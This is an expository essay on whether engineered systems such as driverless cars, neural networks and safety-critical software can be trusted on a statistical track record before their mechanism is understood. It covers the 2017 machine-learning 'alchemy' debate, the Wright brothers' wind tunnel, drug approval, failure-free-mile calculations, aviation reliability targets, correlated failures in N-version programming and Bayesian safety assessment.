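# Deploying Engineered Systems on Statistical Evidence Before They Are Understood, and the Case for Understanding Them

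## The two claims and the dispute over "alchemy" in machine learning

Engineers often deploy a system because it has a good record, even though nobody can explain in detail why it works. Driverless cars are the leading current case. Their software learned much of its behaviour from examples, and the public evidence for their safety is mostly counts of miles driven and crashes. Bridges are the most cited historical case, since builders put up sound ones long before anyone could calculate the forces inside them.

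A statistical record shows how often a system fails for a given amount of use, measured in miles, hours or crossings, but not why it fails. Understanding the mechanism means being able to explain how the system produces its behaviour. The test of that explanation is whether it predicts what the system will do in conditions nobody has yet tried.

Baking shows the difference. Suppose a cook at sea level has made the same sponge cake two hundred times, and it has risen every time. That is an excellent reason to expect the next cake from the same kitchen to be good. The cook then moves to a town at 2,500 metres and follows the recipe exactly, but the cake swells and collapses. The cook could not have predicted this from the two hundred successes, because all of them happened at the same air pressure. Baking powder gives off gas, which expands further at lower air pressure. Knowing this would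 have added almost nothing in the old kitchen, but a cook who knew it would have used less baking powder in the new one from the start.

Arguments about driverless cars and similar systems tend to treat two separate claims as one. The first is that a good enough track record can justify using a system without any theory of how it works. The second is that such a theory is worth having anyway. These are compatible. A patient can reasonably take a well-tested drug while pharmacologists go on studying how it works. The claims conflict only if someone strengthens one of them, by holding that a system must be explained before anyone may use it, or that a good track record leaves nothing worth finding out.

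Someone who defends the claim for the record has to show that the record is long enough to rule out the failure rate that matters. A failure rate is the probability of a specified failure per unit of use, such as deaths per mile. The record must also be representative, covering conditions in the same proportions as the system will meet them later. Finally, the system in use must be the same, or nearly the same, as the one that produced the record.

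The claim for understanding needs a different kind of defense. A defender has to name a benefit that a longer track record would not supply, or would supply only at greater cost, because nearly everyone agrees that knowledge is good and this does not determine how to spend an engineering budget. The usual benefits named are robustness, when people enlarge a system or deploy it widely, and savings in energy and data. The theory also has to be true, since a plausible but false theory can do more harm than having none.

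### What the builders of neural networks do not know

Most of the present argument concerns neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts on examples; nobody writes the rules by hand. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer of units. Deep learning is the training of networks with many such layers. Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure runs the network on examples, measures its error with a formula (the "loss"), works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. In symbols,

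θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old),

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of its slopes, one per weight, and η for the size of the step. Engineers call this gradient descent and repeat it a very large number of times.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and intermediate value in a network, and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than hidden information. An engineer can look up any one weight and find, say, 0.013, but that number means nothing on its own because it contributes to the network's response to almost every input alongside millions or billions of others. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that researchers often cannot tell whether to attribute a behaviour to single units, interactions between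 layers, the training procedure or the data. The builders know how the network was trained and what calculations it performs, but they lack an account, shorter than the calculations themselves, from which they could predict what it will do with an unfamiliar input.

In the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines' panel discussion *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?* (2020), the roboticist Daniela Rus described a network that her group at MIT had trained to steer a car directly from camera images. Experiments had convinced the group that it steered robustly, but they did not understand what its more than 100,000 units were doing, and a map of the parts of the scene on which it based its decisions was scattered all over the picture. The group then built a network of a different design with only 19 units, and its map concentrated on the places where a person would expect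 a driver to look. Rus still had no formula for what the 19 units computed, but thought it was now reasonable to hope for one. A map that matches human expectation gives engineers something definite to test, though it does not prove that the car steers more safely.

### The exchange of December 2017

The best-known quarrel over this state of affairs began in December 2017 at NIPS, the field's main annual conference. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, had won its "test of time" award for an old paper on a simpler family of learning methods. In the acceptance talk, Rahimi said that machine learning "has become alchemy", as the technology news site Synced (2017) reported. He complained of a growing gap between what the field's methods achieved and what its researchers understood. One of his examples was batch normalisation, a popular step that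 rescales the values passing between layers. It worked very well, but nobody could say why. Other examples involved gradient descent itself, where in some cases changing the order in which the computer added up numbers made training produce a drastically different result. According to a later news report, *Google AI Expert*, he was concerned because AI had become too important to society to be developed in such a slapdash way.

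Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks then at Facebook, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the word "alchemy" insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but said that inventing new methods is another important goal and that in the history of technology the artefact has almost always come before the theory. His examples were the telescope, which preceded optics, the steam engine, which preceded thermodynamics, and the aeroplane, which preceded aerodynamics. He argued that this happens because theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance.

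LeCun also called the charge dangerous, citing the field's history. Neural networks came with no mathematical guarantee that training would settle on a good answer, although in practice it did. By his account, researchers therefore abandoned them for more than ten years in favor of methods about which they could prove theorems. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He said that if Rahimi was unhappy with the state of understanding, Rahimi should work on it.

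Rahimi accepted much of this. "Math for math's sake won't help," he wrote in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He saw the problem as one of teaching. Experienced people had built intuitions by running enormous numbers of experiments, but newcomers saw only magic because the field discussed whole models rather than small building blocks. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let the experts pass on what they knew. He also said that alchemical methods were important because they speed up the work and fix immediate problems.

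*An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), posted on Recht's website on 11 December and written on behalf of both speakers, explains that rigour meant better experiments more than additional mathematics. The pair wanted controlled experiments, of the kind a physicist runs to explain a puzzling system, in place of "trying things until they work". They did not want the field to invent less or to slow down. They also pointed out that practitioners adjust the design of a network until gradient descent can train it, so the method's long run of successes comes partly from selecting networks that suit it. A faster optimiser can do worse on the same networks simply because they were chosen to suit gradient descent. This kind of selection bears on any argument from a track record.

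The addendum also corrects the talk. On stage, Rahimi had left out a sentence of admiration for batch normalisation. One of the alarming failures also turned out to have a mundane cause. A change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. A colleague had found this by investigating the failure, which is the kind of work the two men were asking everybody to do.

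Neither of the two claims was in dispute, since both sides were willing to use methods that nobody could explain and both thought explanation worth having. They disagreed about how much of the field's effort should go into explanation, and whether a public demand for rigour would do damage. LeCun took the demand to be for proofs. His story about the lost decade is a good answer to anyone who wants proofs before use, but a weak answer to a request for controlled experiments. There is also a case for searching under the street light. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, concedes that LeCun has a point where the aim is practical, but argues that someone who wants to learn the terrain does well to start where the light is best and work outwards. In a later conference talk and paper, Rahimi and several colleagues turned the plea for rigour into specific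 procedures, including removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works.

### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

LeCun's example of the aeroplane can be checked against the work of the Wright brothers, which historians know in some detail. According to NASA, their 1901 glider developed only a third of the lift they had predicted from the data of the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. They then started again from scratch, according to the historical handbook at NPS History, and built a wind tunnel at their bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, rather than trying one wing after another on the dunes.

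The tests ran from September to December 1901. Benson, in an educational page for the same agency, writes that the brothers compared pairs of small model wings that differed in one variable, and so found that variable's effect on lift and drag. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission counts 38 model wings in the lift tests, and its page *The impact of the tunnel* gives a figure of more than 200 surfaces for the whole programme.

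Designers of the time calculated lift as

L = k × V² × S × C,

where V is the speed of the air, S the area of the wing, C a number from Lilienthal's tables for the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant that bore the name of the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton. To their surprise the Wrights found the tables largely correct. The constant was wrong. The accepted value was 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour) and the brothers arrived at about 0.0033, which lowers every prediction of lift by a third. Since the glider had fallen short by two thirds, the constant could not be the whole explanation, and the brothers also found the curvature of Lilienthal's wings inefficient. They used the new data to design the glider of 1902, which overcame the earlier trouble, and the propellers of the powered machine of 1903.

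So LeCun is right about mathematical theory. Martin Kutta, Nikolai Joukowski and Ludwig Prandtl derived lift from the flow of air around a wing mostly after the first powered flight, and the Wrights managed without their work. But the Wrights did have understanding in the sense defined above, because they could use models a few inches long to predict the lift of a full-sized wing that nobody had flown. Their work in Dayton looks very like the "simple experiments" of Rahimi and Recht, and the example counts as much against tuning a machine until it happens to fly as against waiting for theorems.

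### Medicines without a known mechanism

Medicine is a better precedent for using what nobody can explain. American regulators approved modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, in 1998, based on randomised trials in patients with narcolepsy. The leaflet in the box stated that the mechanism by which it "promotes wakefulness is unknown". Doctors also prescribed aspirin for most of a century before pharmacologists could explain how it relieved pain, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century without a settled account of why it works.

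In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue against the view that hospitals should prefer a less accurate diagnostic program if doctors can follow its reasoning. In London's account, this view models expertise on structural engineering, where experts can explain each decision because the relevant causes are comparatively well known. Causes are less well known in medicine, and medical theories have a poor record. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, though most began with a reason to expect success. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed the theory to be false. London concluded that where causal knowledge is this incomplete, careful testing is a better reason to trust a program than an explanation of its reasoning,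 and that always preferring simpler but less accurate programs will lead to more deaths.

London attached three conditions: regulators should limit each program to the specific task on which testing has established its accuracy, developers should look for situations in which it becomes inaccurate, and hospitals should keep checking it after deployment. *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophical paper on machine learning in medicine, classes London's reasoning as a consistency argument that learned programs should face the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions. Yoon (2021), writing on medical ethics, objects that interpretability should have primacy alongside empirical testing once programs begin to make high-risk decisions.

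London discusses a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than average. The rating was accurate because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved them. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to admit would have withdrawn that care. London argues that the prediction was sound for determining who dies under present practice but useless for determining who needs treatment most, so the program should be used only for the question on which it has passed its tests. That seems right, but somebody has to know where the limits of use lie. The researchers found this limit through a little understanding, when they noticed the asthma pattern in a different model, trained on the same records, whose rules they could read.

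Later in 2019 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in *Intellectual Debt*, started from the same drugs and drew a different lesson. He argued that people who accept answers that work, without looking for the theory behind them, run up an "intellectual debt". Like financial debt, it can be well worth taking on, and he thought it pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown. He worried about the debt accumulating. A system that nobody understands may behave unpredictably in unusual situations, and unexplained systems will also interact with each other. With n drugs on the market, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check for bad interactions, and 2ⁿ combinations of any size.

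Zittrain's most vivid example involves two booksellers on Amazon. One used a program that set its price each day at 0.9983 times the competitor's, and the other's program charged 1.27059 times the first seller's price. Each rule was sensible, and each seller had thousands of good reviews. Together the rules multiplied the price by about 1.27 in every round, and a book about flies reached $1.7 million. At that rate a $50 book passes a million dollars in 42 rounds. Both rules were simple, and the fault lay in their combination. Neither seller's record was evidence about how the rules would interact, but anyone who knew both could have worked it out on paper. Zittrain proposed keeping a kind of balance sheet of where society relies on unexplained answers, and looking first for theories where the stakes are highest. He and London hardly differ on whether to use a well-tested but unexplained system.

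The medical precedent does not fully carry over to driverless cars, because a fleet's road record lacks the random assignment of a clinical trial. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive the drug and which a placebo or the usual treatment. Apart from chance differences, the groups are then alike in everything but the treatment, including influences on health that no doctor has thought of. If outcomes differ by more than chance could plausibly produce, the treatment is responsible. A fleet's operator, by contrast, chooses the city, streets and weather in which its cars run, while the human drivers used for comparison may drive on other roads, at other hours and in older cars. Analysts can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

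A ride company could in principle close this gap by randomly assigning each customer a driverless car or a human driver, but serious crashes are so rare that the trial would have to be enormous. Even a randomised result may not apply elsewhere, because patients in an ordinary clinic often differ from those who enrolled in the trial. A doctor can rely on the result only if the trial's conditions were representative. The medical precedent supports the claim for the record when the evidence comes from randomised trials, which road miles only approximate.

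### The charge of alchemy in 2026

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asks why people call deep learning alchemy but not medicine or neuroscience, which also have incomplete theories. He gives two reasons. First, researchers in a mature science can usually assign a question to a level, such as the cell or the molecule, and settle it there, whereas deep learning has no such agreed levels. Second, the quantities inside a network have no ready meaning, unlike the mass of an electron or the formula of a molecule. The second reason is weaker than it once was. Simon and colleagues note that interpretability researchers, who try to identify the internal computations by which a trained network produces its outputs, have found many recognisable mechanisms in large models, although this research remains largely qualitative.

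The field relies on what Nguyen calls operational rigour in place of theory: benchmarks, testing, monitoring and safety procedures. Aeronautical engineers also test, but within limits that theory has already set, whereas in AI testing "substitutes for" prior understanding. This approach has worked remarkably well for making systems more capable, because developers can train a system directly against the measure they use to judge it. He thinks it will not be enough for alignment, the task of making systems act on the values of their designers or of humanity, because alignment depends on what a powerful system must never do, including in conditions its training did not cover.

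People who expect a theory of deep learning have been wrong before about when it would arrive. At the 2020 panel the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio cited Rahimi and Recht's comparison with alchemy and predicted a theory in two to five years. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues still described the training and use of large models as "more alchemy than science", while arguing that a theory is now emerging. Results supporting this include formulas that predict how a network's error falls as the network grows. At the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines' *Research on Intelligence in the Age of AI* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, thought a theory with the precision of physics unlikely but regarded looser theory as already useful. On the same panel Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said much as LeCun had that the artefact comes first and the science afterwards,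 and called for a hundred times more research into how these systems work.

Judging a network's safety requires knowing when it will remain reliable. As Nguyen observes, researchers often cannot use existing theory to determine this in advance. They also have no generally dependable way to tell when an input lies outside the range of the training data.

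## How long a failure-free record must be

When failures are rare, a track record has to be very long before it can rule out the failure rate that matters, and a short calculation gives the length. Suppose that a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. It gets through one mile safely with probability 1 − p, through two miles with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and through n miles with probability

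(1 − p)ⁿ.

An assessor who has seen n miles without a fatal crash wants to know how large p could still be. By the usual convention, the assessor rules out every value of p that would have made such a clean record less likely than one in twenty. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Rearranged, the formula says that n clean miles give a 95% confidence bound of 3/n, which is the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible.

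Surgeons have the same problem. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no complications. They pointed out that after n patients without a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n, an approximation that works well when n is above 30. So a surgeon who has never cut a bile duct in 100 operations can claim only that the risk is probably below 3%.

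The 95% describes how reliable the method is. A fleet whose true failure rate was exactly at the bound would still produce such a clean record one time in twenty, and the assessor would then be wrong to conclude that its failure rate was below the bound.

### Deaths per mile

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Their human benchmark, the death rate from human driving against which they compared a fleet, was the American figure for 2013: 32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. With p equal to 0.0000000109, 3/p is about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. No known fleet was that large in 2016. A larger fleet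 would cover the same distance in less time.

This is also a hard test for a good car to pass. A fleet exactly twice as safe as human drivers would expect 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only about a 22% chance of getting through them with none. Any realistic plan therefore has to allow for some deaths. Kalra and Paddock give the general formula, which adds up the probabilities of no deaths, one death, two deaths and so on up to the number k that actually occurred:

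C = 1 − Σ (from i = 0 to k) [N! / (i!(N − i)!)] (1 − p)^(N−i) pⁱ,

where N is the number of miles and C the confidence. With one death the fleet needs about 435 million miles to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no worse than the human one. With two it needs about 580 million, and with ten about 1.56 billion. The operator also has to settle the length of the trial beforehand. One who simply keeps driving after each death until the formula comes out right will pass an unsafe fleet more often than one time in twenty.

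So far the aim has been to show that the cars are no worse than people. To show that they are better by some definite amount takes far more driving. If H is the human death rate and λ the fleet's, the miles needed are

n = λ × (z₁ + z₂)² / (H − λ)²,

where z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence and z₂ depends on how sure the tester wants to be of detecting a real improvement. Take a fleet that is truly 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Over 5 billion miles human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. The difference is 11, but a count of 43 easily varies by 6 or 7 through chance alone. At that distance the tester has only an even chance of detecting the improvement. To raise the chance to 80% (z₂ = 0.842), the fleet must drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 518 years.

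Small improvements are the hardest to prove because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates. Kalra and Paddock calculate that proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, a figure they call "almost ludicrous". Even these numbers are low, because they treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

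Less serious events are much easier to study. The table gives the miles Kalra and Paddock calculated for each kind of event, all at 95% confidence.

| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no event at all, a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
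| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The precision of an estimated rate depends on how many events the tester counts, and miles matter only because they produce events. Estimating any rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. Human drivers are involved in about 70 reported injuries for every death, so a tester records 96 injuries in about a seventieth of the distance needed to record 96 deaths.

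We can infer death rates from injury rates only if driverless cars have roughly the same ratio of injuries to deaths as human drivers, and they may not. A car might avoid nearly all the minor collisions that inattentive people cause and still, very occasionally, fail to detect a stationary lorry at motorway speed. Its injury record would look excellent long before anyone had enough data to tell how often it killed people.

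Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars were safe by test driving them before release. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot schemes, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. A developer can collect enough miles to support a claim about deaths only by putting a large fleet on the road, and the miles were supposed to justify that decision.

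### One failure in a billion flying hours

Aviation sets a much stricter target. A common requirement is that each system failure that could destroy an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flying hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this number by starting from one fatal accident per 10 million hours for all the aircraft's systems together, then dividing that rate by the roughly 100 failures that could cause a fatal accident in a typical large aircraft.

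By the 3/p rule, a demonstration needs three billion hours without a failure. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 342,000 years to accumulate them, and a fleet of a thousand would need about 342 years.

The target is not excessive. A system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*), and an airliner contains many such systems.

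The same paper approaches the problem from the other end, by asking what a clean period predicts about the next one. Suppose the assessor begins with no opinion and treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. A system with failure rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after t₀ clean hours the assessor gives each rate a weight in proportion to that number. Averaging over all the rates, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

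t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give even odds of surviving the next thousand. A 95% chance of surviving the next thousand would require 19,000 failure-free hours, and even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a billion. Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody is quite so ignorant at the start, and that an assessor who knows the design well may have good grounds for more optimism. But they argue that representing ignorance differently will not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

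To certify aircraft hardware, engineers test the parts separately and calculate the failure rate of the whole from how they are connected. Software has no parts that wear out, and it fails because of design mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the billion-hour requirement, as then stated, did not count software faults. They quote the industry's standard for aircraft software, which prescribed good working practice instead of a numerical target for errors because the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". They thought it odd to demand a tiny failure probability and then accept evidence that cannot establish one. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American regulator's current guidance on aircraft systems in general, offers its methods as a supplement to engineering and operational judgment.

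### Debugging and diminishing returns

In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, set out to show in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no form of testing could establish such low failure rates for a program. They began with plain testing. If the probability of failure was one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, a tester with one copy of the system would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see it fail once. Ten thousand copies would cut the wait to 114 years, but testers could rarely afford more than ten.

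Engineers repair the faults they find in testing, which makes a program more reliable and might let them predict a very low failure rate from the trend without waiting to observe it, but the gains can shrink as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give the record of one such effort, on a military command and control system. After 40 failures in 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 288.8 units. After 130 failures in 74,364 units, it was 1,054.1. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable, and the total testing time for each unit of mean time to failure had risen from about 22 units to about 70.

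Returns diminish because testing tends to find the worst faults first. Imagine a program with one fault that causes a failure every 100 hours and another that causes one every 10,000. The first will probably turn up within a few days, and removing it makes the program about a hundred times more reliable. The second takes more than a year of continuous running to find, on average, and removing it prevents far fewer failures. Real programs can have many such rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of execution.

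Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs whose failure rates other researchers had measured after each repair. They made the generous assumption that every further repair would cut a program's failure rate by the same factor. In the first program, removing six bugs lowered the rate from 0.98 per input to below 0.001. Reaching the aviation target would require removing 23, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug needed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

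Even this assumes that repairs work, but a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. Littlewood and Strigini say that in some large systems, further repairs eventually have no expected benefit because a change is as likely to do harm as good.

A system that receives inputs rarely is an exception to the argument if a computer can test those inputs quickly, because the tester can then run through a lifetime of use in a short time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need only 1.32 years. They set this case aside because a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs every second in normal use. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini, looking back at their paper after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), agree that simulation has moved the limits. But the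 tester now has to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer was right. Littlewood and Strigini also object to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the money available and the confidence the assessor wants.

Regulators can limit how much reliability is claimed for software. In the 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini mention draft British guidance for nuclear power stations under which nobody may assume that a safety program fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, which is feasible in a laboratory. The plant's designers then have to add separate safety mechanisms to provide any further reliability the plant needs.

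### Redundant programs that fail together

Separate mechanisms suggest a cheaper idea. Let three teams write the same program independently, run all three versions at once and take a majority vote, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each version fails with probability p on a given input, and the failures are independent, the probability that the vote fails is

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p².

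When p is one in a million, which testing can demonstrate, 3p² is three in a trillion. Combining three moderately reliable programs would therefore produce an extremely reliable system without centuries of testing.

This all depends on the versions failing independently, meaning that learning one has failed on an input does not change the odds that another fails on it too. In Butler and Finelli's example, with p at one in a million and one input a second, a system of three independent versions has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in a given hour. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred.

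Butler and Finelli also argue that testing can refute independence between versions of very reliable software but can never confirm it. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester could run the system for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. If the tester then concluded that the versions were independent, the calculated failure rate would be more than 300 times too low. Measuring the rate of joint failure directly would require running the whole system for as long as before.

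The best-known refutation is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

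Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that the number would have been about 127 if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs were wrong. Several students had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not in a computer that rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize from one small program written mostly by people with little professional experience, but they noted that their most experienced real-time programmer had made several of the shared mistakes too.

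This can happen without copying. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, and a failure by one program is a sign that the input is hard. Suppose two teams that never met each write a version that fails on an average of one input in 1,000. If all inputs are equally hard, both versions fail on one input in a million. Suppose instead that 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on any of the remaining 1%. Each version's average failure rate is still one in 1,000, but both now fail on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

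Language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the 1986 specification to AI coding agents and obtaining 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of the programs made the same geometrical error. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three points, which is often larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

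Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence that the method is useful. The average somewhat overstates the benefit, because one bad program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the total, and a vote easily overrules one bad program. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 problems and twelve models. Votes among three or five versions achieved a little over 40% of the improvement that independence would have brought, and less than 30% when all the versions came from the same model. An engineer may well want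 the extra versions, but cannot multiply their failure rates together and offer the product as evidence.

### What the record takes for granted

The first formula in this section multiplies 1 − p by itself n times, which assumes that p is the same in every mile and that the outcomes of different miles are independent. Any argument from a statistical record therefore depends on assumptions about the system, its surroundings and how its failures are related, and a software update can invalidate all of them.

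After a software update the cars run a different program, so strictly speaking the miles driven before it are evidence only about the previous version. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars drives about 1.8 million miles a month. If its developer updates the software monthly and counts only the current version's miles, a month without a death gives an upper confidence bound of about 160 deaths per 100 million miles, some 150 times the human rate of 1.09. With 10,000 cars the bound would be 1.6, still above the human rate.

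Most developers would call this far too strict, with some reason, because an update that corrects a street name on the passenger's screen should not erase years of evidence. But adding all the versions' miles together assumes that no update made the car more dangerous, which is part of what the record was meant to show. Any position in between requires an argument about what the update changed and what it left unchanged. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, and that a series of small improvements earns trust only when the interactions among the parts are simple and well understood. This argument is harder to make when the update retrains a neural network, because training may alter every weight and leave no part that engineers can identify as unchanged. So once the system changes, relying on its earlier record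 requires some understanding of the mechanism.

The record must also come from representative conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in fair weather and 20 in snow. If 1% of its test miles were snowy, its record would show about 0.7, well below the human rate. In a city where 10% of the miles are snowy, the same car's rate would be 2.45, more than twice the human rate. A software update can also change the driving conditions unintentionally. It may open more roads to the cars, or make them pull out more boldly at junctions, so that other drivers react in ways the earlier version never had to handle.

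Finally, the events must be independent, or the analyst must model how they depend on one another. A crash that kills two people is one event, even though it causes two deaths. If a hundred cars with the same software reach the same flooded street on the same evening, they will probably all cope or all fail, so the hundred encounters provide little more evidence than one. If miles come in blocks of m that succeed or fail together, the fleet needs 3m/p miles instead of 3/p. An update strengthens this dependence because it can introduce the same new mistake into every car at about the same time, and the miles driven before the update provide no evidence about that mistake.

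Even an excellent long record can end this way. Littlewood and Strigini mention the American telephone switches that reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Engineers traced the outage to an error in a software update that AT&T had installed the month before. As each switch recovered from a fault, the signals it sent out crashed neighbouring switches.

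## How knowledge of the design shortens the record needed

The figure of 275 million miles applies to an assessor who knows nothing about a car except how far it has driven. In practice, assessors also know something about how engineers designed and checked it. Bayesian updating is the standard way to combine such knowledge with a driving record. The assessor states how probable a claim is before the test, then adjusts that probability according to how much more likely the results are if the claim is true than if it is false.

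Suppose a good car has a 90% chance of finishing a test without a failure, and a bad car a 30% chance. An assessor who thinks the car is equally likely to be good or bad starts at odds of 1 to 1. A clean test is three times as likely if the car is good as if it is bad, so the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. A second clean test raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%. An assessor with good reason to start at 9 to 1 would reach 27 to 1, or 96%, after a single clean test. These percentages are probabilities that the car is good, unlike the 95% in the RAND calculation.

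The hard part of a full calculation is choosing the prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. No engineer can justify that much detail, and analysts often choose a distribution that makes the algebra easy. This choice can determine the result when the record contains no failures, though it hardly matters when there are hundreds.

### The least favourable prior

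*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. The assessor states only a prior confidence, which is the probability, before any road experience, that the design meets its safety goal. Many prior distributions are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the road test.

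In their example the developer aims at a car a hundred times safer than human drivers. The goal, ε, is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, but the claim to be proved is only that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate, p, of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The prior confidence that the car meets the goal is θ. The least favourable prior allows two possibilities. With probability θ the car's rate is exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and with probability 1 − θ it is just above p. A car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect, because a much worse one would probably kill someone early in the test.

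After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Setting the odds to 19 and taking logarithms gives, to a very close approximation,

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰).

When θ is 90%, the numerator is ln(2.11), or 0.747, and n is 69 million miles. When θ is 10%, the numerator is ln(171), or 5.14, and n is 476 million miles. The RAND figure of 275 million miles lies between these and is close to the 273 million that an assessor who starts at 50% needs.

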